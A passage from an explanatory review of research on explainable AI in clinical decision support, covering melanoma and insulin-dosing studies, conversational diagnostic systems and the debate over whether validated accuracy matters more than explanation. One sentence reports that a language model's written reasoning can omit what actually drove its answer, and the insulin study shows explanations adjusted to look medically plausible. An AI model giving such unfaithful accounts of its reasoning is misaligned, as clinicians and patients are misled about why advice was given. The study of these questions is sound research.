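Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles, rose by 2.8 percentage points, or less than half an additional correct image per dermatologist. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In the larger part of the study, with 51 dermatologists, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0%. In the smaller part, with 25 dermatologists in more controlled conditions, it rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, an increase that could be due to chance.

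The dermatologists always assessed the images first without the explanations and then with them. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors don't remember medical images well enough for this repetition to affect the results. They may be right about memory, but the dermatologists could also have become more used to the task or paid closer attention the second time. Giving half of them the explanations first would have controlled for these effects.

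It's also unclear whether the dermatologists became better at spotting the system's errors. In the cases with usable eye-tracking data, they disagreed with the system in 109 of 753 diagnoses without explanations and in 95 of 753 with them. The system's balanced accuracy was 86.5% on the larger set of images from which the team drew the test cases. That was higher than the dermatologists' average, even with the system's help, so they could have become more accurate just by deferring to it a little more often.

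The explanations did not have to be faithful to have this effect. An earlier version of the system had learned only from images that dermatologists had annotated. To improve its accuracy, the team gave the network one output for the diagnosis and another for the characteristics. Both outputs use the same underlying network, but this design does not guarantee that the characteristic shown on the screen influenced the diagnosis. The characteristic might still be useful as a second opinion about what is visible in the mole.

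### Insulin doses and explanations that agree with doctors

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, went further in making explanations fit medical knowledge. Their neural network recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. A version of the Shapley value that also scores pairs of inputs explains each dose. Some of these explanations struck doctors as wrong, so the team chose the scores that minimise

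mismatch with the network + λ₁C₁ + λ₂C₂ + …,

where each C measures how badly the explanation breaks a medical rule and each λ sets how much that rule counts.

In one case, doctors had cut a patient's insulin before lunch from 6 units to 3, and his blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. A doctor would take this as a reason to give more insulin. The original explanation showed this lowering the recommended dose, and the revised one showed it raising the dose, although the network had not changed. If the original score was an estimation error, the rule corrected it. But if the network really had lowered the dose for that reason, the rule hid a fault that the doctor needed to know about.

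Three specialists rated the explanations, and the share they judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. Because they judged agreement with medical knowledge, their ratings measure plausibility and don't show whether an explanation was corrected or only made to look right.

Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 cases, at least a week apart for each kind of help.

| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
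|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the expert panel's dose, in units | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Clinicians did significantly better with the explained system than with no AI, but not significantly better than with the recommended dose alone. The improvement came mainly from the four junior clinicians. Senior clinicians became more confident, but their accuracy changed little.

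In ten cases the team secretly replaced the explanations with false ones, made by shuffling the scores among the inputs. The benefit of the explanations, measured by a combination of accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians. He and colleagues conclude that poor explanations are dangerous. The result also shows that clinicians pay attention to what an explanation contains, though it's less clear how they used it. Some may have believed the false reasons, while others may have noticed that the reasons were absurd and rejected a good dose. Clinicians who rejected a good dose for this reason were checking the advice as they should, but the false explanation misled them.

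### Conversational systems

Systems that give advice in conversation can explain themselves in ordinary language, which might avoid the problem of heat maps that come without a verbal explanation. In an experiment reported in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung diseases with the help of a conversational system. The system presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text, and the researchers varied how often its advice was wrong.

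The format of the explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, but the reliability of the advice did. Doctors were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable system and 95.5% with the less reliable one. They trusted highlighted text most and found decision trees the least demanding, while flowcharts took the longest. Every condition included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether having one helps, and scores this high left little room for improvement. It does show that doctors can trust one format more than another without diagnosing any better.

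Trust is a particular concern here because, as the tests with planted hints showed, a language model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized simulation published in September 2026, was designed to measure the danger of misplaced trust. Physicians questioned a simulated patient by voice, some with live suggestions from an AI system. The researchers expected the suggestions to raise accuracy but also to make physicians more likely to submit a wrong diagnosis that the AI had proposed. Recording both outcomes is a better test than recording accuracy alone.

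The wider literature is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which examined explanations or ways of communicating uncertainty. Thirty-eight of these reported benefits and 22 reported drawbacks, such as over-reliance or extra mental effort, so at least seven reported both. Few of the 140 studies measured patient outcomes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

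### Whether validated accuracy is enough

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that in medicine, whether a system works matters more than whether anyone can explain it. He says that to justify its advice as an expert would, a system would have to connect the advice to causal knowledge of the disease and to principles of treatment. Doctors often lack that knowledge themselves, as with metformin, and plausible theories have led them to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore considers careful tests of accuracy a safer guide.

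Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that current explainability methods fail in ways that make them unsuitable for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation, both on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere, and warn against requiring explainability for clinical use.

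Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that the benefits of a system depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output, so a less accurate system that people understand may do more good. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, but argues that they can still help clinicians understand how a system behaves, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions.

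The experiments mostly support London and Ghassemi's group on catching errors in single cases. Biased advice did far more harm than heat maps could undo, and reliability affected the general practitioners' accuracy, while the format of the explanation didn't. Clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) seem to have similar priorities. They insisted on accurate predictions but weren't troubled when explanation methods disagreed, because they put their own assessment of the patient first. They found explanations most helpful when these matched their own thinking, which is probably when a doctor is least likely to discover a mistake.

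The chest X-ray study supports both sides. Testing the networks on other hospitals' images, as Ghassemi and colleagues recommend, was enough to reveal that they were unreliable. But DeGrave and colleagues point out that such a test would miss some shortcuts. If men everywhere were more likely than women to have COVID-19, a network could do fairly well in every hospital by recognising the patient's sex. A network trained to detect collapsed lungs could likewise rely on chest drains, which are common wherever doctors treat the condition. Researchers can expose these shortcuts by testing each group of patients separately, and explanations can suggest which groups to test. That is a strong argument for having specialists examine explanations before a hospital adopts a system, but it doesn't show that a busy doctor can do the same job one patient at a time.

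The best evidence for Hatherley and colleagues' view is that doctors often ignore good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to each judge 24 skin lesions before and after seeing AI advice.

| First judgement | AI advice | Cases | Dermatologist switched to the AI's answer |
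|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 82 |

They gained 139 right answers and lost 82, a net gain of 57 in 5,352 judgements, or about 1%. Following the advice every time would have gained 815. The researchers set how often the advice was wrong, so the size of that missed gain doesn't carry over to real clinics. But a highly accurate system does little good if doctors disregard it. London would see a different lesson here, since he complains in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own judgement and undervalue statistical methods that often outperform it.

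Explanations may partly reduce that reluctance, since the dermatologists in the melanoma study agreed with the system slightly more often when they were given explanations. But explanations can also persuade doctors to agree when the system is wrong. If the aim is only to get doctors to use a good system, showing them how well it performed on patients like theirs might work as well, and it wouldn't make any individual mistake more convincing. None of these experiments compared the two approaches.

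The remaining argument is that patients deserve reasons. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (2026) describes tools for assessing blood clots in the lung whose explanations highlight each patient's risk factors, which helps clinicians explain the results and share the decision with the patient. London's accuracy-first view helps less here, because a patient deciding about surgery usually wants to know more than how often a machine is right. But most of what she needs to know is about her illness, including what the doctor found, what the treatment is likely to do and how certain anyone can be. A doctor can often answer those questions from medical evidence without knowing how the network reached its advice. If the patient asks why the system recommended surgery for her, the doctor needs a faithful explanation or has to admit to not knowing. An explanation adjusted to agree with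 medical opinion could give the patient a sensible reason that played no part in the system's recommendation.
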